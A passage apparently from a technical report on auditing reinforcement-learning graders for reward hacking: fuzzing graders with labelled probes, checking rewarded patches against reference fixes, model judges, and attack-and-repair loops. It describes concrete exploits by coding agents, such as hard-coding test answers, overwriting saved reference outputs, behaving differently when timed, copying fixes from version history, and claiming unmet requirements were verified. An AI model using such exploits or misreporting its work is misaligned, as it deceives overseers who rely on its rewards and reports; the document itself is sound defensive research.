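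## Fuzzing the grader with outputs known to be right or wrong

Submitting corrupted copies of a correct output is a form of fuzzing, a standard way to test software. A fuzzer feeds a program many automatically generated inputs and records which ones it mishandles. Here the program is the grader, and each input, or *probe*, is an output that a policy might have written. The evaluator constructs each probe so that they know in advance whether it is correct.

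Fuzzing needs no model, whereas an attack needs one that can and will cheat, as well as someone to check every success. A script can write thousands of probes in seconds and rerun the same ones after every change to the grader. It can also submit correct probes to measure how often the grader rejects good work. But the script produces only the kinds of mistake its author thought of.

### A fuzzer for three kinds of grader

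Ray built a fuzzer for graders that check answers to sums, run tests on short Python functions, or check tool calls, which are structured messages a model writes to operate another program. For all three kinds, the fuzzer starts from seed tasks, each with a prompt, the correct answer and the rules for a valid output. A script applies a list of mutations with known effects to produce many probes per task. Two graders check every probe, a loose one with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them. The fuzzer logs both decisions with the probe's true label, and Ray computes all the results from these logs.

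Suppose a seed task asks for 17 + 25, and a valid output must give the result after the words "Final answer". The loose grader takes the first number in the output and accepts it if it is within 0.5 of 42. The strict grader reads only what follows "Final answer" and requires exactly 42. Five invented probes show how the two differ.

| Probe | Correct? | Loose grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
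| "Final answer: 42" | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Final answer: 84/2" | Yes | Rejects (reads 84) | Accepts |
| "42 was my first guess. Final answer: 43" | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| "Final answer: 42.4" | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| "The sum is 42" | No, the marker is missing | Accepts | Rejects (finds no answer) |

Four figures summarise such a test:

- The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong probes that the grader accepts: 3/3 for the loose grader and 0/3 for the strict one.
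- The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct probes that it rejects: 1/2 and 0/2.
- *Acceptance* is the share of all probes that it accepts: 4/5 and 2/5.
- *Coverage* is the share of all probes that it can parse, whatever it then decides: 5/5 and 4/5.

Ray calls a probe an exploit candidate if the loose grader accepts it and the strict one rejects it. This comparison also works on outputs without a known label, but a disagreement then shows only that someone should check the output.

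### Finding the check that matters

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the loose graders accepted an average of 83% of the wrong answers to sums, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. Ray then added the strict checks one at a time. For sums, each version of the grader graded 120 wrong answers.

| Version of the grader | Wrong answers accepted |
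|---|---|
| Accepts the first number anywhere in the output | 100 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also parses numbers strictly | 0 |

Requiring a marked answer removed 72 false accepts, because the grader could no longer pick the right number out of a wrong response. Strict number parsing removed the other 28, which had a marked answer with a wrong value. The contradiction check removed none, but it came after the marker requirement, which may already have removed the probes it would have caught.

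For tool calls, adding five checks to the grader cut false accepts from 437 of 500 to zero. Every check removed some, and comparing the values in the message with those the task required removed the most. For programs, false accepts fell from 55 of 100 to 26 when the grader stopped accepting printed text as a result, then to zero with hidden tests. Because the script records which mutation produced each probe, its log can help locate the faulty part of the grader, which an overall error rate cannot do.

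### Zero false accepts from a tool that could parse nothing

Ray also ran some of the probes through three existing open-source tools. Two, math-verify and a checker based on the algebra library SymPy, compare mathematical answers. The third, jsonschema, checks whether structured data has the required form.

| Tool | False accepts | False rejects | Acceptance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10/60 | 0/40 | 50/100 | 90/100 |
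| SymPy checker | 0/60 | 0/40 | 40/100 | 76/100 |
| jsonschema | 0/80 | No correct probes | 0/80 | 0/80 |

The jsonschema checker had zero coverage because it rejected every probe before checking it. Its false-accept rate was still as good as the SymPy checker's, since a program that rejects everything never accepts a wrong output. The false-reject rate could not reveal the problem either, because the set contained no correct tool calls. An evaluator should therefore include correct probes in every set and count parsing failures separately from wrong outputs that the grader parsed and rejected.

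All ten false accepts by math-verify were outputs that gave the right value in running text but did not properly mark it as the answer. Ray describes them as a mismatch with the stricter format rules. A designer who cares only about the value could count all ten as correct, and math-verify would then have no false accepts.

The SymPy checker accepted all 40 correct answers and no wrong ones, so the 24 probes it failed to parse were all wrong. It might still reject correct answers in formats those 40 did not include, and Ray warns that a grader in real use may have to accept several valid formats.

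### How much a template search can show

Ray tested how quickly a search could find a false accept from the reward alone by having the search submit answers from a fixed pool of templates. The loose grader for sums rewarded a wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and the loose grader for tool calls did so in 98 of 100. Every trial with the loose graders found a false accept within four queries, but no trial with the strict graders ever found one.

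These figures depend heavily on the pool. If each query were an independent random draw, finding an exploit within two queries 94% of the time would mean that about three quarters of the draws were wrong answers that the grader rewarded. A language model that usually gets sums right would take far longer to produce such an answer.

Ray also trained a very simple policy that learned only how often to use each template. When trained with the loose grader for sums, the policy reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 17% of its answers. When trained with the strict grader, its average reward and the share of its answers accepted were both about 0.91. So the same optimiser could learn to answer correctly when the reward was sound.

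These results don't measure how common such bugs are. Ray wrote the faulty graders, the probes that trigger their faults and the strict graders that fix them, so the faulty graders' high false-accept rate and the strict graders' low one largely follow from the design. The tasks are toy problems, such as simple sums and reversing a string, and no language model was involved. The only evidence about graders in actual use is the test of the three open-source tools.

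### Corrupting a correct output

For 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's outputs instead of using templates. A program scaled the values, added noise, shuffled rows, filled columns with a constant, cut files short, or inserted infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). It made 780 corrupted outputs, about 20 per task, and submitted each one to the task's real grader.

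On 35 tasks, the grader rejected every clearly wrong output whose error exceeded its stated precision. On four others, it accepted scaled or corrupted outputs with errors larger than the stated precision. The grader for the remaining task checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum, which the task also asked for, were all NaN.

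None of Rajan's attacks had broken any of these five graders. Attacks and mutation find different faults because an attacker starts without the correct output and looks for a way to avoid computing it. A loose tolerance doesn't help much with that. One of the five graders accepts a susceptibility map with every value multiplied by 1.34, but to exploit this, a model would first have to compute a map that was correct except for its scale. Mutation starts from the correct map, so it can test the tolerance directly.

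The leap-year task shows the difference in both directions. We can mutate the correct program by making one small change at a time:

```
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)   # correct
year % 4 == 0                                            # passes, wrong for 1900
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 500 == 0)   # passes, wrong for 2400
year % 5 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)   # fails the test for 2024
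```

The three unit tests accept two of the three mutants, so they check the rule for centuries poorly. But small changes to the correct program will never produce the list of two years, which an attacker would probably try first, or a program that overwrites the tests.

Loose tolerances can still matter in training, even if they are poor shortcuts, because a policy whose values are a third too high would get no extra reward for making them more accurate.

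Mutation also works only if the change makes the output wrong. Replacing 400 with 16 in the leap-year program looks like an error but leaves the program correct for every year, because a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Scientific outputs can be harder to judge. Rajan did not repair the grader for the susceptibility map, because someone who knows the field has to decide how much an acceptable method may underestimate the values.

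### Testing whether a grader ranks outputs correctly

Many graders give partial credit, so training depends on which of two outputs scores higher. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used probes to test this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

In their task, a list of rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the user's role and the type of data involved. A language model sees the rules and the decision, and has to explain which features were responsible. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can try them all and find every minimal set of features that is enough to force the decision. The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of the cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of such a minimal set that the explanation covers:

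$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed grader. The sufficiency grader checks only how far the cited features suffice to force the decision. Another scores recall but not precision, and a third checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. The other four add random errors, merge similar features, use an outdated list of rules, or have a language model pick out the cited features.

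The probes were six kinds of explanation, written for 60 situations. Some cited exactly the right features, some only half of them, and some all ten features. Others gave only the decision, stated the wrong decision, or cited only irrelevant features. Arunkumar and colleagues computed two figures. The *selection error* is the probability that, of two probes with different true rewards, the grader scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The *signed gap* is the average of the grader's score minus the true reward. A grader with a positive gap is optimistic, which means it scores the probes too high on average.

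Suppose a decision depends on four of the ten features. An explanation that cites only those four has a true reward of 1. Citing two of them gives $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$, for a reward of 0.67. Citing all ten gives $P = 0.4$ and $R = 1$, for a reward of 0.57. The sufficiency grader might score the three explanations at 1, 0.6 and 1. It correctly ranks the four-feature explanation above the two-feature one, ties the four-feature explanation with the ten-feature one, and wrongly ranks the ten-feature explanation above the two-feature one. The selection error is therefore (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5, and the signed gap is +0.12.

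For a pass/fail grader and probes that are either right or wrong, the selection error is the average of the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate. For math-verify, this is (0.167 + 0)/2, or about 0.08. A grader that rejects everything because it cannot parse any output has a false-accept rate of 0 but a false-reject rate of 1. Its selection error is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

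### Which flawed graders did damage in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps with each grader while recording the true reward. Its true reward on 96 held-out cases started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

| Grader used for training | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
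|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random errors (15% per feature) | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

With the sufficiency grader, the reported reward reached 0.940 in the first run while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The recall-only grader, which also ignores padding, had the same effect.

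The grader that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error, but training with it did not lead to the lowest final true reward. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards in a group were usually all equal, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. To predict how much damage a grader will do, an evaluator also needs a short trial run to see how often the rewards in a group differ.

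Graders with a low selection error did little harm even if their scores were wrong. The grader with outdated rules scored explanations too low on average but mostly ranked them correctly, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact reward.

How much the sign matters is less clear. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error, but they count only the steps in which the model could learn. The sufficiency grader and the random-error grader had similar selection errors with opposite signs. Compared with training on the exact reward, the final losses were 0.20 and 0.23 for the sufficiency grader and 0.19 and 0.22 for the random-error grader, so the overall damage was nearly the same. But the random-error grader gave scores below the true reward, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong,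 whereas the sufficiency grader's scores were near-perfect despite the loss.

These results also shouldn't all be called predictions. The selection errors in the table come from probes on the training tasks, which Arunkumar and colleagues ran only after this first set of training runs. They had expected the padding beforehand but have no timestamped record of that expectation.

A second set of runs was a better test because most of the predictions were recorded before it began. It used different training software, two models and several configurations. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency grader led to a lower final true reward than the exact grader, and the difference was more than two standard errors in seven of them. Every model again cited more features.

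The size of the loss did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the first set but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the second. The number of trained parameters, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. The model's starting ability mattered in one case, where a better-prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.087 and a weaker version lost 0.017. With the decision-only grader, the loss was 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in another that differed only in its random seed.

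Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the probe test on 14 real access policies and got similar results. Training on those policies caused no measurable damage, but the task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps. The selection error is therefore useful for deciding which graders are too risky to train on, but not for predicting how much damage training would do to a model.

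### What a clean run shows

If a grader handles every probe correctly, this shows only that it has none of the faults those probes could trigger. *envfuzz* (hinanohart, 2026), a small early-stage fuzzing tool for training environments, describes such a result as "no exploit in this catalog" rather than as proof of safety.

If the probes are independent random draws from a generator, the formula for a count of zero applies. If the grader rejects all 3,000 wrong probes, the 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate for wrong outputs from that generator is 0.1%. A fixed list of 3,000 templates gives no such bound because it is not a random sample.

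When fuzzing does find faults, the evaluator has to decide whether to continue. The Good–Turing estimate can help. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing by comparing a fuzzer with an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Each test input is like an insect, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. If $n$ inputs have revealed $f_1$ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next input reveals a new kind is approximately

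$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the $n$ inputs at random. Its behaviour is missing from the other $n-1$ inputs only if it occurred exactly once, which has probability $f_1/n$. Testing a new input after the first $n$ is almost the same situation, so the chance that it shows a new behaviour is about $f_1/n$.

Suppose an evaluator draws 2,000 wrong probes at random and the grader accepts 58 of them. Grouping these by the bug responsible gives seven classes, with 30, 15, 8, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. The 1,942 rejected probes form one more class. Three classes have a single member, so the estimated chance that the next probe reveals a new bug is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, the evaluator would need about 670 more probes to find a new bug.

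Many bugs can remain even when each new probe has a low chance of finding one. Ecologists also estimate the number of unseen species, as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that gives 9/2, or four to five undiscovered bugs, although such small counts make the estimate very rough.

If the grader accepts no wrong probes, there are no classes of bug to count, and $f_1/n$ is zero however many probes are run. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) therefore also counts other behaviours, such as the path each input takes through the program's code. Suppose 5,000 wrong probes produce no false accepts, but 20 paths through the grader's code occur only once. The next probe then has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new behaviour. A first false accept would also be a new behaviour, so its chance should be no higher. The formula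 for a count of zero gives a tighter bound, 0.06%, but the 20 rare paths mean that the probes have probably not yet reached every part of the grader.

In one of Böhme's tests, a fuzzer ran for a week on a program that decodes images. It tried 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths but no crashes. That was nearly all of the estimated 5,408 paths it could reach.

When one input can show several behaviours at once, $f_1/n$ estimates the average number of new behaviours per input. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) treats this as an upper bound on the chance of seeing anything new. For example, if one probe among 5,000 runs ten lines of code that no other probe reaches, all ten count as seen once. The estimate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%, even though only one probe in 5,000 (0.02%) was unusual.

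The estimate can also be too low, because it assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays about the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that revealed something new and mutate them further. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error then rises over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites that paper as showing that earlier methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk. Ray's fuzzer has an adaptive mode of this kind. After one round of mutating the exploit candidates, their share of the probes for sums rose from 51% to 100%, so an estimate from the first round would not have applied to the second.

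Even with independent probes, the result holds only for the generator that produced them. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. A script that only rewrites answers to sums will never forge a test result, so its estimate doesn't cover forged results. The 0.15% is also not a natural exploit rate, because a policy may write some kinds of wrong answer much more or less often than the script does. Adding a new type of mutation changes the generator, so the evaluator has to restart the count.

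## Confirming that a rewarded output is really wrong

A fuzz probe comes with a known label, but an output written by a policy or an attacker does not. When the grader rewards such an output, the output could be an exploit, an honest mistake or a correct solution. Counting every rewarded attack as an exploit makes the attack success rate too high, because attackers sometimes solve the task, while dismissing every output that looks reasonable makes it too low. The natural exploit rate has the same problem, and because it is often close to zero, a few wrong labels can change it severalfold.

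### Comparing an output with a reference solution

Rajan checks each passing patch against the benchmark's reference solution in two stages. In the first, a script strips spacing and comments from the lines the patch changes and checks whether the remaining text matches the reference. A match means the supposed exploit is the correct fix.

The second stage runs the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the bug report, the reference and the unlabelled patches, then writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks each input as covered by the bug report or not. The script runs twice on the reference, to find and drop inputs with unstable results, and then once on each patch. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the reference's on any remaining input.

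On the leap-year task, a program that calls Python's `calendar.isleap(year)` would have different text from the reference but give the same answer for every year. The two-year list would differ from the reference on 1996. A program that raises an error for years before 1582, when the Gregorian calendar did not exist, would differ on 1204, so it would count as an exploit under this rule, although many people would call it a valid solution.

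In the first audit, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests with 25 patches on 14 of the 49 tasks. Five patches matched the reference's text and two more behaved like it on every input. Three tasks had no other passing patches, so excluding these seven cut the share of hackable tasks from 28.6% to 22.4%.

Attackers return the correct fix more often when they have not seen it. Over three runs without the excerpt from the reference, 28 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing "exploits" were correct fixes, compared with 6 of 141 with the excerpt. The model named one patch "Copy right matrix (minimal true fix)". Rajan suggests that the shortest patch that passes is often the real fix, though the model may also have memorised fixes from this public benchmark. Attacks without the excerpt are closer to the policy's situation in training, but they also have the greatest need for a check that the passing patches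 are really wrong.

Before the script ran, a person also read the 20 patches that reached the second stage. The reader and the script identified the same two as behaving like the reference. Of the 18 that differed, the reader considered only 11 clear hacks and the other 7 borderline. One borderline patch returned an empty result only for an empty list. The reference did so for any empty collection, but the bug report mentioned only the list.

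The same 49 tasks therefore give four different rates:

| Rule for calling a task hackable | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some attacking patch passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| A passing patch differs from the reference on some input | 11 | 22.4% |
| A reader calls a passing patch a clear hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| A passing patch differs on an input the bug report covers | 4 | 8.2% |

The last rule misses half of the tasks where the reader found a clear hack. For example, one patch worked only for a database with the name used in the test. The script found a difference, but only on inputs it had marked as outside the bug report.

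### From 60.7% to 6.4% on the same training data

The choice of rule mattered even more when Rajan audited the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. SWE-smith fine-tuned this model on 5,016 runs by a coding agent, and kept each run because its patch passed the task's tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Each task came from a bug that SWE-smith had inserted into working code, so the reference solution reverses the bug.

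Rajan set aside the patches that matched the reference, then took one of the remaining runs for each task in 12 software projects. The second-stage check gave a result for 873 of these runs.

| Rule for calling a rewarded patch wrong | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| At least one of two reviews calls it a wrong fix | 92 | 10.5% |
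| The first review calls it a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |
| Both reviews call it a wrong fix | 56 | 6.4% |

For the first review, Claude Opus 5.5 examined the 169 patches that differed on an input from the bug report. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences were in things like ordering and formatting, and in 15 cases the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. The wrong fixes included a patch that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

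Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the same patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes but called another 32 patches wrong. A third review, of 40 random cases, agreed with the first on 90% of them and with the second on 88%. All the reviewers were Claude models, so they could make the same mistakes, and no person labelled any of the cases. The evidence is stronger for 55 of the 60 wrong fixes, because each fails a new test that the reference passes.

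The 19.4% may not be an upper bound, although Rajan calls it one. The other 361 patches that differed from the reference were not sent for review, and a patch is also wrong if it breaks something the bug report doesn't mention. The first audit showed that clear hacks can differ from the reference only on inputs the report doesn't mention.

A similar audit of R2E-Gym, another public training set, found that 16.7% of 485 patches differed from the reference on an input the task description covered. The first review classified 26 of them (5.4% of the 485) as wrong fixes, and the second confirmed 25. Another 59% differed only on other inputs, compared with 41% in SWE-smith. Rajan attributes the higher rate to R2E-Gym's references, which are real feature changes that developers could have written in many valid ways. The raw difference rate depends partly on the kind of reference, so comparing it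 between datasets could be misleading.

In a third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the reviews confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384 rewarded runs (2.3%). For two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same code change, so a patch that ignored the bug still earned full reward.

### Valid alternatives and missed errors

An evaluator can mistake a valid alternative for an exploit, or accept a wrong solution because the check missed the error. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both mistakes by separating what the task requires from what the reference solution happens to do, such as using a particular wording for an error message when the task doesn't require it.

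They reject a passing submission only if they have a *witness test*, which must meet three conditions:

- It checks a requirement of the task statement.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The submission fails it.

The first condition keeps valid alternatives from being counted as wrong, and the second catches tests with wrong expectations. One model writes the tests, and another checks them against the task statement without inferring requirements from the reference.

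In one task, the official tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. A submission passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it impossible to decompress. A test that tries to decompress the file would confirm that the submission is wrong, since the task requires a usable file.

Requirements that the task statement only implies are harder to handle. If more than half of the tested models skip such a requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the task statement and do not reject submissions for skipping it. But they acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because tests never reward meeting it. If training teaches most models the same shortcut, this rule could lead them to excuse the shortcut as an ambiguity in the task.

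Their audit rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing submissions across five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from a later version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The models and runs also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the audits' different rules for confirming that a patch is wrong. About 40% of Rajan's patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to the 43.5% rejected in the other audit. Two screening models then both flagged 47 patches as wrong, and a stricter review by a model classified 12 of these as wrong, 20 as harmless and 15 as uncertain.

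Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. Models made the final decisions in both audits, so neither audit establishes how many of the differing patches are wrong. Having people who know the software judge a random sample of those patches would be more informative than another automated review.

Even a good witness test can mislead when the evaluator applies it to other submissions. In a reduced version of their audit, Yao and colleagues ran each confirmed test on all the other passing submissions for the same task, without reviewing the new failures. The full audit rejected only 49.2% of the submissions that this version rejected. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task statements.

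Even careful reviewers cannot always tell whether a differing output is wrong. According to Yao and colleagues, people using an earlier comparison tool, PatchDiff, confirmed that 28.6% of the differing patches they reviewed were wrong, but could not judge most of the patches they reviewed either way. An evaluator should report such cases separately, because counting them as exploits or as correct would hide the uncertainty.

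### Hidden tests, model judges, people and exact checks

Hidden tests can show that an output is wrong, but not why. Gabor and colleagues found 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were exploits, and three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Hidden tests can also miss errors. Three other shortcut solutions, all from Claude Sonnet 4, passed every visible and hidden test because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

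Model judges can recognise the method behind a solution. GPT-5 caught 10 of the 12 exploits that Gabor and colleagues had confirmed by hand in solutions from two coding agents, and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 solutions. It missed none on problems with clear rules, but the reported exploit rates imply that only about four of the exploits were on such problems. By the formula for a count of zero, GPT-5 could still miss up to 53% of similar exploits. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would probably not be among the 12.

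Model judges appear less reliable in other settings. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 judge passing runs, all of which were cheats. The judges missed some of them, including ones where the agent justified code that broke the specification as "backward compatibility". Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse on the benchmark's real software projects than on its short contest problems.

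In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), judges often dismissed empty or trivial implementations as poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more directed prompt. They also relied too heavily on whether the user in the log seemed satisfied. Every judge flagged the same 3.5% of honest runs in the sample. The paper presents this low figure as a sign of consistency, but a vote among the judges would not have corrected these shared errors.

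False alarms matter most when exploits are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's figures for a judge that missed 16.7% of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. Suppose 1,000 rewarded outputs contain 10 exploits. That judge would flag about 8 of them and 46 honest outputs, for an apparent exploit rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 1%. If $r$ is the share flagged, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate, the corrected estimate is

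$$\hat{p} = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f} = \frac{0.054 - 0.046}{1 - 0.167 - 0.046} \approx 0.01$$

The correction works only if the evaluator knows the error rates precisely. If the false-alarm rate were 5.4% instead of 4.6%, the estimate would be zero. When exploits are this rare, it is safer to confirm each flagged output by running it, and to check a sample of unflagged outputs for misses.

A judge also needs the right evidence. Gabor and colleagues showed their judge only the problem and the final program. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. GPT-5 could not see the test, so cheating to pass it could look like an honest mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives its two judges the files each agent read and wrote, the agent's calls to the grader, its final program and recomputed scores. The judges first decide whether the agent improved its score illegitimately, then identify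 the method.

Luo and colleagues add a second judge to challenge the first one's verdict. If the first judge labels a pass legitimate, the second looks for a violation without being shown that verdict. If the first labels it unearned, the second checks whether the evidence is sound. Another model settles disagreements. This procedure changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

Two of the paper's authors also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 34 about whether the pass was earned, and on 31 about whether it was legitimate, unearned or a violation. One was consistently harsher than the other. The judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but with so few runs, their error rate on similar cases could still be as high as 9.2%. This comparison excluded the eight disputed runs, which were probably the hardest.

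An exact check avoids these disagreements, but few tasks have one. If the leap-year task covered only the years 1583 to 9999, a program could run a submission on all 8,417 inputs and determine whether it is wrong. The access-policy task of Arunkumar and colleagues had few enough combinations for this approach, but most software has too many.

### Unearned passes and deliberate cheating

A correct output can still be an exploit, as when o3 copied the grader's identifiers. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that searched a project's version history, found the developers' fix and submitted a nearly identical patch. The patch would look correct when compared with the reference, but Luo and colleagues count the pass as a violation because the task was to work out the fix.

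The same match can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what the attacker had access to. In Rajan's one-shot attacks, the attacker could not search the project, so a match meant that it had produced the right answer from reasoning or memory. In a run with access to the version history, a match could be evidence of copying, but confirming this requires checking the log.

Intent is harder to establish than copying. One task required a version field to default to "1.0". The agent noticed that this made existing tests fail, so it removed the default. It admitted in its summary that the field was now empty, but still claimed to have verified every requirement. Luo and colleagues call this a violation because the log shows that the agent knew it had not met the requirement. If the agent had submitted the same code because it overlooked the requirement, its pass would have been unearned but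 not a violation.

Luo and colleagues' labels can be debatable even with a full log. In an image-rendering task, an agent compared its output with the target and then added a correction for parts of one row. This raised the similarity score from 0.988 to 0.994, past the required 0.99. Luo and colleagues label the pass unearned but find too little evidence to call it a violation, although another reviewer could reasonably call the correction deliberate.

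Reporting only violations can hide most of a grader's false accepts. On 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, GPT-5.1 Codex had 31 unearned passes, but only 2 were violations, so counting violations alone would miss the other 29. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 unearned passes, of which 71 were violations. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of the contrast between the models.

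### A minimum record for each exploit

Incomplete records can make an exploit impossible to confirm later. In a small attack on R2E-Gym, Rajan kept only excerpts of the submitted files. Four of the 16 tasks had passing exploits, but for two of them, every exploit's stated strategy resembled the correct fix, and the excerpts were not enough to check whether the submissions were really wrong. The result was therefore a range of 2 to 4 hackable tasks. In another experiment, a later run overwrote a results file, and 19 of the 20 exploit texts that the software then read differed from the ones Rajan had verified.

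The table shows what an evaluator should keep, using the two-year list as the example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the task and grader, and the reward | `leap(year)` with tests for 2024, 2023 and 2000; reward 1 |
| Model, prompt, access and attempt number | Calendar policy, told to pass without implementing the rule; could see the tests; attempt 1 of 20 |
| Complete output and log of the run | `return year in (2000, 2024)`, with the full log |
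| Requirement that the output breaks | True for all leap years of the Gregorian calendar |
| Input or test that shows the error, with both results | 1996: the reference returns True, the output False |
| Who or what decided, including any disagreement | Calendar rule; no disagreement |
| Evidence about intent, kept separate from correctness | The prompt asked for a cheat, so this attempt does not count towards the natural exploit rate |

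When the output is correct but the agent obtained it improperly, the evaluator should record the forbidden action from the log instead of an input that shows an error. If the evaluator can provide neither, the case should stay in the undecided group. Similarly, in the attacks by Zeng and colleagues, a judge separates confirmed hacks from legitimate solutions and unexplained rewards.

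## Repairing the grader and attacking it again

After confirming an exploit, the evaluator has to change the grader so that it rejects the exploit but still accepts correct work. The evaluator then has to attack the changed grader, because blocking one exploit often leaves similar ones open. For example, a test for 1996 stops the two-year list but not a longer list that includes 1996. Hidden tests on many random years would stop any list of practical length, but not a program that overwrites the tests.

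A task from KernelBench shows how many repairs one grader can need. The agent has to write a faster program for averaging a large array on a graphics processor. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra attack the grader and repair it in turn, which led to five exploits and five repairs:

| Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved reference outputs with zeros, then return zeros | Pass only the solution file to the grader |
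| Read the saved reference outputs and return them | Run the submission before the reference outputs exist |
| Change the reference program while the submission runs | Run the submission as a user who cannot edit that program |
| Return correct results when checked and zeros when timed | Check the output of every timed run |
| Compute the result once, then return the stored copy | Use a new input for every timed run |

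The last exploit would probably have worked from the start, since the timed runs had always reused the same input, but the attacker had easier exploits until then.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found that the same trick worked when they attacked early graders for their own coding benchmark. Storing old outputs made an encryption function look 194 times faster, while the reference solution was only 38 times faster. An exploit found on one task is therefore worth trying on others, and so is a repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a shared store of repairs for 100 KernelBench tasks that use the same grading code. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

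### Moving the grader out of reach

Zeng and colleagues start by moving the grading into a separate sandbox. A script runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files it changes, which gives a first list of the files the grader needs. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh container and runs the tests there, so the agent can no longer replace the program that runs the tests or leave behind a process that rewrites the result.

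On the 102 Terminal Bench tasks, this step alone cut the per-attempt success rate of Claude Opus 5's hinted attacks from 95.4% to 18.3%, and of its blind attacks from 69.9% to 30.1%. White-box attacks still succeeded 96.1% of the time, down from 99.3%. The sandbox mostly prevents the grader hijacking the hints describe, but it doesn't help when a test checks too little.

The list of files also has to be narrow. On a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the first list included the whole project folder, so an agent could still submit its own tests in place of the real ones. Later repairs restricted the list to the one file the agent had to change.

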